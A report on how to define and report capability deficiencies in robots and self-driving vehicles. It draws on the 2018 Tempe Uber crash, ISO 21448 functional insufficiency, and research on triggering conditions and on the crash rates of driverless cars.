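# Capability deficiencies in robots and self-driving vehicles: what counts as one and how to report it

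## Embodied agents and the vocabulary of failure

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, through a robot or vehicle. Examples include a driverless car and a home robot that follows spoken directions from room to room. Such an agent can behave dangerously even when every sensor, motor and computer is working, because it does not see, remember, plan or decide well enough for the situation. Researchers call this shortfall a capability deficiency when it arises under conditions that the makers meant the agent to handle. Safety standards and the law use other terms, such as "functional insufficiency" in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

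Physical action leaves less room for mistakes than work on a screen. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots, and names five constraints on physical action. The agent observes only part of its surroundings, and simulation captures only part of what its actions may cause. Many actions are irreversible, the surroundings keep changing while the agent computes, and the agent often cannot confirm that an action had the intended result.

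### One cycle, from perception to decision

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, study agents that follow directions in ordinary language through unfamiliar homes. They divide the work into four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision. Suppose someone in the kitchen tells a robot to cross the living room and go through the green door into the bedroom. Perception turns the camera images (ahead, left and right in the paper's simulator) into objects, obstacles and a layout, and matches one of the objects to the words "green door". Memory records which rooms the robot has visited and what it saw there, so that it does not search the same place twice. Planning lays out a route through the living room to the bedroom. Decision picks the next movement: forward, left, right or stop. After each movement, the cameras deliver new images and the cycle repeats.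 The run succeeds if the robot stops close enough to its target before it runs out of steps.

Each capability relies on the output of the others, so an early mistake spreads. In one simulated run, the robot stood directly in front of the mirror named in its instructions, did not recognise it, and walked away. Everything after that followed from this mistake, although each leg of the journey was fine on its own. In another run, the robot was told to walk to a different bedroom. It got there, lost its record of having started in the first bedroom, and left again.

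A driverless car goes through much the same cycle, but faster and with more at stake. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the records of the car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive without a human driver. Radar detected her first, and the system's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

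| Seconds before impact | Label the ADS gave her | Path the ADS predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
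| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The ADS predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). Whenever the label changed, the ADS stopped using the history. After each change it therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along a lane with the traffic, never that she would walk across the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it kept labelling as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the ADS then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

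The unstable label therefore caused the system to lose its stored history, which led to a bad prediction and a plan based on it. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software was not the only problem, however. The human operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

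### Separate modules and single networks

Uber's system was modular, with separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the classical arrangement and says its main attraction is that engineers can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others. The arrangement also made the Tempe timeline possible, because one module passed a label and a predicted path to the next, and investigators could read these off for each moment.

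The handovers between modules are also the weak point. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that errors accumulate from module to module, and engineers train the modules towards objectives that sometimes conflict. A labelling module can score well on labelling yet change its output often enough to ruin the predictions downstream.

The alternative, usually called an end-to-end design, is a single learned network that turns sensor data into movement. If the network also takes instructions in words, it is a vision-language-action model. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from PAISI, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to promote safety research on such models, explains one popular way of building them for robots. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text. They reassign the least-used units of its vocabulary so that each stands for an action instead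 of a piece of text. Then they train the model further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, each paired with the camera images and the task description, until the model outputs the action units that reproduce what the people did. The developers never specify a "perception" or "planning" step.

Driving systems described as "end-to-end" vary more than the name suggests in how much an outsider can see inside them. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (WorldBench Team, 2025), networks that go straight from images to action without any language are opaque. The same survey describes dual-system designs, in which a slower language-based model deliberates and a separate planner handles the fast, safety-critical driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, because many systems with that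 label keep a good deal of internal structure and differ from a pipeline mainly in that developers train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. When diagnosing a deficiency, it is more useful to know which intermediate results a system exposes than whether its developer calls it "end-to-end" or a pipeline.

An agent with no perception module can still have a perception deficiency. The *Multimodal Embodied Agents* survey defines each capability by what it contributes to the task, so one model may supply several capabilities and several models may share one. Its list also differs from the four above, consisting of perceive, anticipate, plan, act and verify, with memory partly connecting the five. Because there is no agreed list, a writer who blames "planning" has to say what the word covers. Of the 64 benchmarks in the survey, only 5 explicitly assess anticipation and 3 assess verification.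 On the others, a weakness in either shows up, if at all, as a lower rate of finished tasks.

### Fault, error, failure and hazard

Computer engineers developed a vocabulary for such chains of problems well before vision-language-action models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that matter here. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, such as a car hitting someone or a robot stopping in the wrong room. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong predicted path held in the car's computer. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. When one component fails, its bad output acts as a fault on the component that receives it, so problems can spread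 along a chain of modules.

In the Tempe crash, the rule that discarded an object's history fits the definition of a fault. It was dormant while an object's label stayed the same and became active when the label changed. The wrong path predictions were errors, and the collision was the failure. But the definition calls a fault the "adjudged" cause, which leaves room for judgment. Another analyst could as reasonably choose the unstable labelling, or the decision not to assume a goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Failure attribution, the search for the capability and the step that caused a failure, is an attempt to base that choice on evidence.

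Robot researchers use two of these words, "error" and "failure", a little differently. Chen and colleagues define an error as a difference between a capability's actual output and the correct one, which a tester can measure. They define a failure as a task left uncompleted, which is too narrow for safety purposes. A robot that reaches the bedroom but knocks over a child on the way has completed its task but has still failed. The definition of failure must therefore include unsafe behaviour during a task as well as failure to complete it.

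Many errors cause no failure, so a count of errors is a poor measure of danger. Suppose the robot, on its way across the living room, labels an armchair as a sofa. The wrong label stays in memory, but the robot still goes through the green door on time because the instruction mentions neither piece of furniture and the armchair is not in the way. Avižienis and colleagues give three general reasons why an error may cause no failure: the system may never need the part of its state that holds the error, it may overwrite the error before using it, or some redundancy, planned or accidental, may stop the error from affecting the system's external behavior.

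The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering, where it means a potential source of harm. Whether a hazard exists depends as much on the situation as on the machine. A robot that wanders an empty flat looking for a bedroom has failed but endangers nobody. Carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler, however, is a hazard even if the robot makes no mistakes. Behaviour is hazardous when it creates or worsens a hazard, whether or not harm follows.

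Of these terms, "fault" is the closest to a capability deficiency, since a deficiency causes errors. Avižienis and colleagues list "deficiency", along with "bug", "defect" and "flaw", among the words people use for particular kinds of fault. (Their taxonomy also has a heading called "capability", but it concerns the competence of the people who build or run a system.) They also recognise faults in the specification itself. A system can do exactly what its specification requires and still deliver something its users cannot accept, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Uber's ADS was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision that it could no longer avoid, so its weak response in the last second was correct by that design. Uber changed the design after the crash.

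### The operational design domain and the safety case

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system's developers designed it to work. The NTSB traces the concept to a US Department of Transportation policy of September 2016, under which an ODD should cover speed range, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions. For the Tempe tests, Uber allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, and only on routes it had mapped in advance. The car could drive by day or night and in most weather, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off a mapped route, but the human operator was responsible for keeping to the weather limits. The crash happened at night on a mapped route, on a dry road and within the speed limit, so by these limits the car was inside its ODD. None of the listed limits concerned how people might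 cross the road. A home robot's ODD could leave a similar gap if it specified a single floor, indoor lighting and no open stairs but did not mention pets.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It usually starts from one broad claim, for instance that a delivery robot can share a pavement with pedestrians without injuring them, and breaks it into narrower claims, such as those about detection and stopping distance, until each rests on test results, analysis or field records. Avižienis and colleagues similarly stress justification when they define dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". A good report of a capability deficiency identifies the particular claims it undermines. A safety case for the Tempe tests, for example, would have relied heavily on the claim that a lone human operator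 would stay alert and step in. Uber could check this from recordings but, the NTSB found, rarely did.

### Who reads a deficiency report

Developers read a report to change the system, so they need to know which capability went wrong, at which step, and what it should have produced instead, because the repair depends on these details. Chen and colleagues suggest combining views from neighbouring moments when perception misses an object, and joining short-term and long-term memory better when the robot forgets a room. They propose replanning on the way and setting time budgets when routes are too long, and limiting the robot's freedom to deviate when it departs from a sound plan. A developer who knows only that the robot never reached the bedroom cannot choose among these repairs. After Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, a repair nobody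 could have specified knowing only that there had been a collision.

Operators, the companies or people who run the agent day to day, mostly cannot change the software. They need to know the conditions in which the deficiency appears, what it looks like from outside, and how to respond, such as by avoiding a route, slowing down, adding a second person or taking over. The operator in Tempe was the main safeguard in an emergency, yet the ADS did not alert her when it began to withhold braking. An operator who knows that the system may lose track of someone crossing between junctions can at least watch for people there.

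Regulators have to decide whether a system they did not build may stay on the road. They need a description of the risk that they can compare across companies, an account of the safeguards in place in the meantime, and evidence that someone outside the developer's team can check. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and to evaluate whether each plan contained appropriate safeguards, including ways to monitor the human operator. At the time, the self-assessments were voluntary, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

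## Shortfalls in a system with no broken part

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. Engineers who follow it list the ways the whole vehicle could become dangerous and set a safety goal for each. Then they guard against random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that dies, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake that recurs whenever the same code runs. The method is based on the assumption that the vehicle is safe as long as it works as its designers intended.

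That assumption is unreliable for a car that has to interpret a street. The camera, software and brakes can all meet their specifications while the car drives into something the software did not recognise. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448 to cover this gap. The standard deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk (roughly, risk that society would not accept) from hazards that arise because the intended function, or the way engineers built it, is not good enough. Its introduction gives three examples of causes: the system may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, it may cope badly with variation in sensor input or the environment, or its decision algorithm may behave in ways people do not expect. These causes matter most for systems that use machine learning.

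ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is still in its first edition, although ISO has marked it for revision. It replaced a 2019 specification and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. It covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

The border between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that the shortfalls covered by ISO 21448 could be considered systematic faults, as they would be under Avižienis and colleagues' broad definition of "fault". In practice, engineers use ISO 26262 to stop a system from deviating from its intended function, and ISO 21448 to question whether that function is adequate. In the Tempe car, the rule that discarded a pedestrian's tracking history ran exactly as Uber had written it, so a search for deviations would have missed it.

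### Two kinds of functional insufficiency

ISO 21448 calls such a shortfall a functional insufficiency and divides it into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. One of ISO's examples is a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the safe distance. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor whose range is too short or a computer that is too slow.

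One component can have both an insufficient specification and insufficient performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of an object detector. If engineers specified a detection range that is too short for the roads in the ODD, the specification is insufficient. If the range is adequate but the detector misses too many obstacles within it, the performance is insufficient. Developers would fix the first problem by changing the requirement and the second by building a better detector.

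Machine learning blurs this distinction because training data take the place of a detailed specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves much undefined. Someone still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row it can tolerate. Suppose a network misses people in wheelchairs because its training images contained few of them. An analyst could call this a gap in the specification or a limit of performance, but it is more useful for the developers to know which examples the data lacked.

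Under ISO's definition, a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that link, engineers call the weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency.

The part about misuse matters when a human supervises the machine. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver watches, with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm follows when the assistant steers wrongly, the driver is not looking, and the camera fails to detect this. That takes two functional insufficiencies, one in sensing the road and one in monitoring the driver, each with its own trigger. The Tempe crash was similar in that the system's label for the pedestrian kept changing and no one was monitoring the operator.

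### From insufficiency to harm

A functional insufficiency can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition activates it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a cruise control with a functional insufficiency: its radar has too narrow a field of view. On a straight road, the car ahead is always in view and nothing goes wrong. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead on a bend. The radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the cars collide.

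In ISO's model, the triggering condition makes a component produce a bad output. That output, alone or combined with bad outputs from other components, makes the vehicle behave hazardously, for example by failing to brake. Whether harm follows depends on the surroundings, such as whether anything is in the way, and on whether anyone regains control in time.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima found this model too coarse for sensors and AI, whose errors come and go from one moment to the next. Their refinement, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), accounts for time. If a detector misses a stopped car in a single camera frame, the approaching car briefly fails to brake, but it can make up for this by braking harder afterwards unless the misses persist. STEAM therefore treats the sequence of errors as the cause of hazardous behaviour, and calls a description of all the sequences bad enough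 to cause it a "hazardous error pattern". For example, a pattern might cover every sequence in which the detector misses an obstacle for more than a set total time during an approach, whether in one stretch or several.

In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that its detector should detect from 60 metres away. On a dry road, full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 25 metres, so it can travel another 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds, before it must brake. A detection gap of a tenth of a second uses up 2 metres of that margin, and a gap of two seconds results in a collision. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, and the longest gap that still lets it stop in time is half a second. An error pattern that was harmless on the dry road is therefore hazardous on the wet one, although the detector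 performs just as well.

Road friction in this example affects the outcome but not the camera image. STEAM sorts the conditions of a scenario by these two effects. An obstacle in the lane has both, since it changes what the camera records and determines whether a lack of braking does harm. The obstacle's colour changes only the camera image. Analysts can ignore conditions that have neither effect. Only a condition that affects the system's inputs can be a triggering condition, so an investigator who wants to know why the detector missed the car should look at colour, lighting and weather. Speed and friction help explain why the miss was dangerous.

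A sequence of errors in one module can set off another in the next, as the changing labels did in Tempe. Errors are harder to define in prediction than in perception, and harder still in planning. Perception has a ground truth, because the object was either there or not. For prediction, Czarnecki and Kuwajima count it as an error to leave out a likely future, such as a turn that another car could plausibly make. They judge a plan by its quality or by its distance from a desired policy.

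MoSAFE, the method paired with STEAM, works backwards from a hazardous behaviour, such as an unintended interruption in braking. The analyst identifies the least that would have to go wrong in each component to produce that behaviour. Developers can then test for the resulting error patterns, set an upper limit on how often each may occur, and use the results as evidence in a safety case.

### Known and unknown scenarios

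ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four classes by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to shrink both hazardous classes, known and unknown. When they discover a hazardous scenario, it moves from unknown to known. They can then improve the system until the scenario is no longer hazardous, or restrict the system's scope so that it should never meet the scenario.

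The unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult ones because engineers can't count scenarios that nobody has thought of. They can look for them by reasoning about the design, as Conrad and Schildbach did, or by searching through driving data, as a team led by Bosch researchers did.

#### A trajectory planner examined on paper

Conrad and Schildbach studied a trajectory planner, the part of an automated car that works out its path and speed. Their planner, designed for German motorways, solves an optimisation problem every 50 milliseconds, covering the next six seconds. Among the paths that avoid collisions and keep the tyres within their grip, it picks the one that best balances progress along the road against distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles, and harsh or wasteful use of the controls. They assumed that the actuators were healthy and that the map, the positions of other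 vehicles and the predictions of their movement were reliable, with known margins of error. Any remaining hazard therefore had to come from the planner or its interaction with other parts.

They then applied methods that ISO 21448 suggests in general terms. They searched the ODD for situations the planner could not handle, examined the planner's connections to other modules, studied each kind of output it could produce, combined extreme values of wind, friction and tyre stiffness, and collected triggering conditions from earlier studies and German road signs. They identified 40 numbered triggering conditions, several with variants, and 14 functional insufficiencies.

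Some shortfalls are omissions. Drivers on a German motorway must open a lane for ambulances in a traffic jam, but the planner had no manoeuvre for this. Others come from combining parts that work well separately. The planner and the controller that follows its path both correct the car's course, so a gust of wind on a bridge could make the car oscillate.

Another problem is that the planner's view covers only the next six seconds, so a car going too fast cannot stop in time for a queue of stopped cars that first appears at the edge of that view. Conrad and Schildbach therefore cap the speed at the planning time multiplied by the available deceleration. At 10 m/s², the strongest braking they allow, the cap would be 216 km/h, well above the 130 km/h limit of their ODD. But the original ODD also allowed very slippery roads, with a friction coefficient of 0.15. Braking there reaches only about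 1.5 m/s², which lowers the cap to around 32 km/h.

Their revised design adds a backup planner, which runs a different solver on a separate computer and ignores comfort and traffic rules in an emergency. It also adds special driving modes, such as one for opening an ambulance lane and another for wrong-way drivers. They also restricted when and where the car can drive, raising the minimum temperature in the ODD from −20 °C to +4 °C because of snow and ice, and limiting the car to stretches with a game fence because of large animals. They left unclear right of way at merging lanes to future research.

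The study is a desk analysis, and its list depends on what two specialists could think of. Conrad and Schildbach say that large-scale simulation must still confirm that the combinations of extreme values cause problems, and that many triggering conditions from the literature might affect other parts of the car instead of the planner. The list is therefore best read as a set of potential insufficiencies.

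#### Driving data searched for surprises

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used recorded data to direct the experts' attention. They worked with a car that had four lidar sensors on its roof and drove mostly on European motorways. They wanted to know why its perception software missed objects.

Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. In their diagram, an object could go undetected because something hid it (occlusion), because part of it lay outside the sensor's view (truncation), or because of reflections, which depended on road conditions and light. The team filled in the tables from 80 per cent of the data. They then searched the remaining 20 per cent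 for scenes that were improbable under the network, flagging any scene in which more than 5 per cent of the objects had outcomes that ranked among the rarest 5 per cent in the training data.

This left about 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to inspect. In the test for missed objects, the experts looked at 62 flagged scenes. They suggested a new triggering condition for 33 of them, such as dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions or cars loaded on a trailer, and found no explanation for the other 29. In eight scenes they blamed mistakes in the reference labels, so the lidar may not have caused some of the apparent surprises.

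The team then tested several changes to the network. If a new arrow captured something real, the network should find fewer scenes surprising.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
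| Motorway or urban setting affects missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) affects missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The experts did not accept the effect of the urban setting because the data contained only 863 points from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from motorways.

The traffic density result is useful, but it shows only that the network fits the data better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third factor missing from the diagram could explain the link. They measured missed objects, not dangerous driving, so in ISO's terms dense traffic remains a potential triggering condition until someone shows that the misses last long enough, and happen in the wrong places, to make the car behave hazardously. The method also needs labels for whatever the experts want to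 test, and it cannot find a condition that the car never recorded.

### A definition in four conditions

In this report, a "capability deficiency" is a shortfall in a capability, under conditions the agent is meant to handle, that causes or could cause hazardous behaviour even though no part is broken. ISO 21448 does not define the term.

An agent has a capability deficiency only if it cannot reliably do some part of its work, such as recognising a pedestrian or remembering a room. The term is narrower than "functional insufficiency", which also covers limits of the machinery. For example, a delivery robot may correctly judge that it must stop on a steep ramp but have brakes that are too weak by design to hold it. This is an insufficiency of specification or performance, but not a capability deficiency, because the robot's perception and decisions were adequate.

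The shortfall must appear under conditions the agent is meant to handle. Burton writes a safety requirement for a learned model as a contract:

for every input *i*, A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the system, M(*i*) is the model's output for input *i*, and G is what the output must satisfy. The contract applies only when A holds, so a shortfall is a case in which A holds and G does not. G can allow some errors, such as a few missed detections that do not occur in a row.

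A shortfall counts as a capability deficiency only if it causes or could cause hazardous behaviour. It can be reported before any accident happens, but whoever reports it should be able to name a realistic triggering condition and the hazardous behaviour that would follow. A robot that mistakes an armchair for a sofa has a weakness in perception, but not a capability deficiency unless the mistake could endanger someone.

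Finally, a shortfall counts as a capability deficiency only if no broken part causes it. If a loose cable blanks the camera, the problem falls under ISO 26262 or its equivalent for robots. One accident can involve both a broken part and a deficiency.

### Hard cases

Suppose a driver switches on a motorway system in a town, and the car runs a stop sign. ISO treats switching the system on there as direct misuse, whether or not the car had a way to prevent it, and as a potential triggering condition. The failure to react to the sign is not a capability deficiency, because the makers never meant the system to drive in towns. But they may well have meant it to detect that it was not on a motorway, and in that case its failure to do so is a deficiency. The same reasoning applies to a car that drives out of its ODD on its own. At Level 3 of driving automation, a human must be ready to take over,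 so the system has to request a takeover in time. At Level 4, the system must bring itself to a safe state, and a car that keeps driving because it failed to detect that it had left its ODD has a deficiency.

A cracked lens is a hardware fault, but a sensor that is only dirty isn't broken. ISO mentions a sensor blocked by ice alongside leaving the ODD as something that calls for a response. Mud and ice are ordinary for a car that drives in winter, as are fingerprints for a home robot. If the makers meant the agent to work with some dirt on the lens and it misses people, the agent has a perception deficiency. If they required a clean lens, the agent still has to detect that its view is blocked, and it may have a deficiency in that ability.

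An ambiguous instruction makes it less clear what the agent should have done. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the pan over there", and it sets the hot pan at the edge of a table, within a child's reach. ISO 21448 comes closest to this case when it mentions "divergent human expectations" and notes that a system's intended behaviour may not match what the driver expects. If an instruction has two harmless readings, the robot has no deficiency even if it picks the one the speaker did not mean. If one reading is dangerous, the robot should choose the safe one or ask, and a robot that can do neither has a decision deficiency. Blaming the robot would be unfair if neither the instruction nor its sensors revealed the danger.

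A system can have a capability deficiency even if nobody specified the hazard. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it. This is an insufficiency of specification, and it is also a capability deficiency if the sign stands on a road where the car is supposed to drive. Otherwise developers could avoid deficiencies by writing shorter specifications. The Tempe car's ODD did not mention people crossing away from crosswalks, but it did include city streets at night, where people do so. It is hard to decide how much the makers should have foreseen. A dog in a home is easy to foresee, but a stranger case, such as an object falling from a bridge, needs an argument that the makers should have foreseen it, although Conrad and Schildbach did list that case.

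An agent may also be able to do the right thing but rank another goal higher. In the motorway planner, engineers choose a weight for each objective. If they weight progress too heavily relative to distance from obstacles, the car will pass other vehicles closely even though it has located them accurately and could easily keep clear. ISO treats goals and values as parameters of the intended function, and gives the example of putting pedestrians' safety above monetary damage. A bad ranking is therefore a functional insufficiency, but it is better not to call it a capability deficiency. A simple test is to change only the priorities. If the agent then behaves safely, it already had the capability, and more training in perception would have been wasted. Real cases can involve both problems. Uber's built-in braking delay, which looked like a wrong priority in the crash, was partly a way to cope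 with unreliable perception.

The last case is an agent that does not notice its own limits. An agent that recognises them can slow down, stop or ask for help. Conrad and Schildbach's planner reports with each solution whether it found the best path, found a merely acceptable one, proved that no safe path exists, or gave up without an answer. Either of the last two reports can trigger the backup planner. A learned model's confidence scores can serve a similar purpose, provided they are calibrated. As Burton explains, about 80 per cent of the objects detected with a confidence of 0.8 should be there. If only half of them are, the rest of the system will rely too heavily on those detections. Failing to recognise a limit is a capability deficiency whenever the design relies on the agent to do so. Oddly, the two kinds of failure fall under different standards. Conrad and Schildbach would treat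 a wrong report from their planner as a software fault under ISO 26262, whereas an overconfident network runs its code exactly as written and falls under ISO 21448.

### How far the idea reaches robots

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, so it covers neither home robots nor test cars like the one in Tempe. A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard. According to ISO, it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components. It therefore combines the concerns of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The testing company UL describes it as an extension of both. It too is in its first edition, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

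This document's scope is again limited to road vehicles in series production. ISO allows its use as a reference for AI components outside the vehicle where no guidance exists for their own field, but that passage does not mention robots. A robot maker can borrow the reasoning but cannot claim that the document covers its product.

The established robot standards start from different concerns. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the installations around them. Much of the protection it calls for, such as guards, emergency stops, and limits on speed and force, works whether or not the robot correctly identifies what is in front of it. A speed limit reduces the harm a perception error can do, but it does not help anyone describe the error. ISO 13482, on personal care robots, comes closer to the idea of a capability deficiency because its first edition, from 2014, lists incorrect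 autonomous decisions and actions among the hazards designers must address. However, that edition predates ISO 21448 and does not pair insufficiencies with triggering conditions as the road-vehicle standard does.

Several bodies are working on standards for humanoids and other robots that learn. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) reports that China set up a technical committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence in late 2025, and has released national standards for several stages of a humanoid's life. ASTM's robotics committee is developing test methods for humanoids and for robots in public areas. The white paper also lists five gaps in current standards that an industry workshop in Singapore identified in July 2025, including AI safety and reliability, workplace safety, and the certification of quality and performance. Until there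 is an equivalent of ISO 21448 for robots, anyone who writes of a robot's "functional insufficiency" should say that the term comes from a standard for road vehicles.

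## When a shortfall is serious enough to count as unsafe

Every agent has limits that could cause hazardous behaviour in some circumstance, even if rare. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian every week should be taken off the road, but one that will fail once in its life to recognise a mattress lying in a tunnel may not need to be, although both have a capability deficiency. Engineers, companies, regulators and courts use four tests to decide whether a deficiency is serious enough to count as unsafe: whether the risk is unreasonable, whether a human would do better, whether the agent broke a rule or a duty of care, and whether its behaviour contradicts a claim in its safety case. An agent can pass one test and fail another, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in 2026.

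### Unreasonable risk

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In the underlying definitions, which Koopman and Widen (2024) trace in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

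That wording sets no numerical limit, so someone has to choose one. Car engineers usually do this hazard by hazard, reducing each until it is acceptable on its own. Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a law professor, point out that the car safety standard ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from all the hazards. Suppose a company accepts any hazard that injures someone less than once in 10 million miles. A car with 40 unrelated hazards, each just under the limit, could injure someone about every 250,000 miles. The standard also gives a hazard a lower risk rating if a driver could bring it under control, which is a problem when the car has no driver.

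UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks of the whole vehicle, and it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. But it leaves whoever writes each safety case to define how much risk is acceptable.

### The case for counting total harm

One way around the missing number is to compare driverless cars with human drivers. If the cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers they replace, a regulator who holds them back because of one bad behaviour causes injuries that would not otherwise have happened. These injuries are easy to leave out of the decision because nobody can name the people who would suffer them. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect driverless cars to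 be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

The best independent evidence for this view comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers used 736 crash reports that companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between July 2021 and December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available.

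Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade journal, reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 200. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. They hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40 per cent less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that cautious robots merely cause other people's crashes.

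Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. *Rise of the machines* limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined. Its results don't show how safe another company's cars are, or how safe Waymo's would be with later software or on roads they had not yet driven.

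Whether a self-driving car counts as safe also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the resulting standard unlivable and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A robotaxi should be compared with the bus if its customers would otherwise have taken one.

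### What an average can hide

The industry calls a better-than-human average "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen argue that a fleet can achieve it and still drive negligently in one kind of situation, or shift risk from one group of people to another. They imagine a technology that halves all road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Driverless cars replace them and kill 50, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths inside vehicles fall from 80 to 10, but the risk to pedestrians doubles, which can't be seen from the total alone.

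Koopman and Widen also consider events that crash counts leave out. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Nobody definitively linked any of them to an injury, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine to avoid a crash delays help for someone else. Eleven of the 74 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls.

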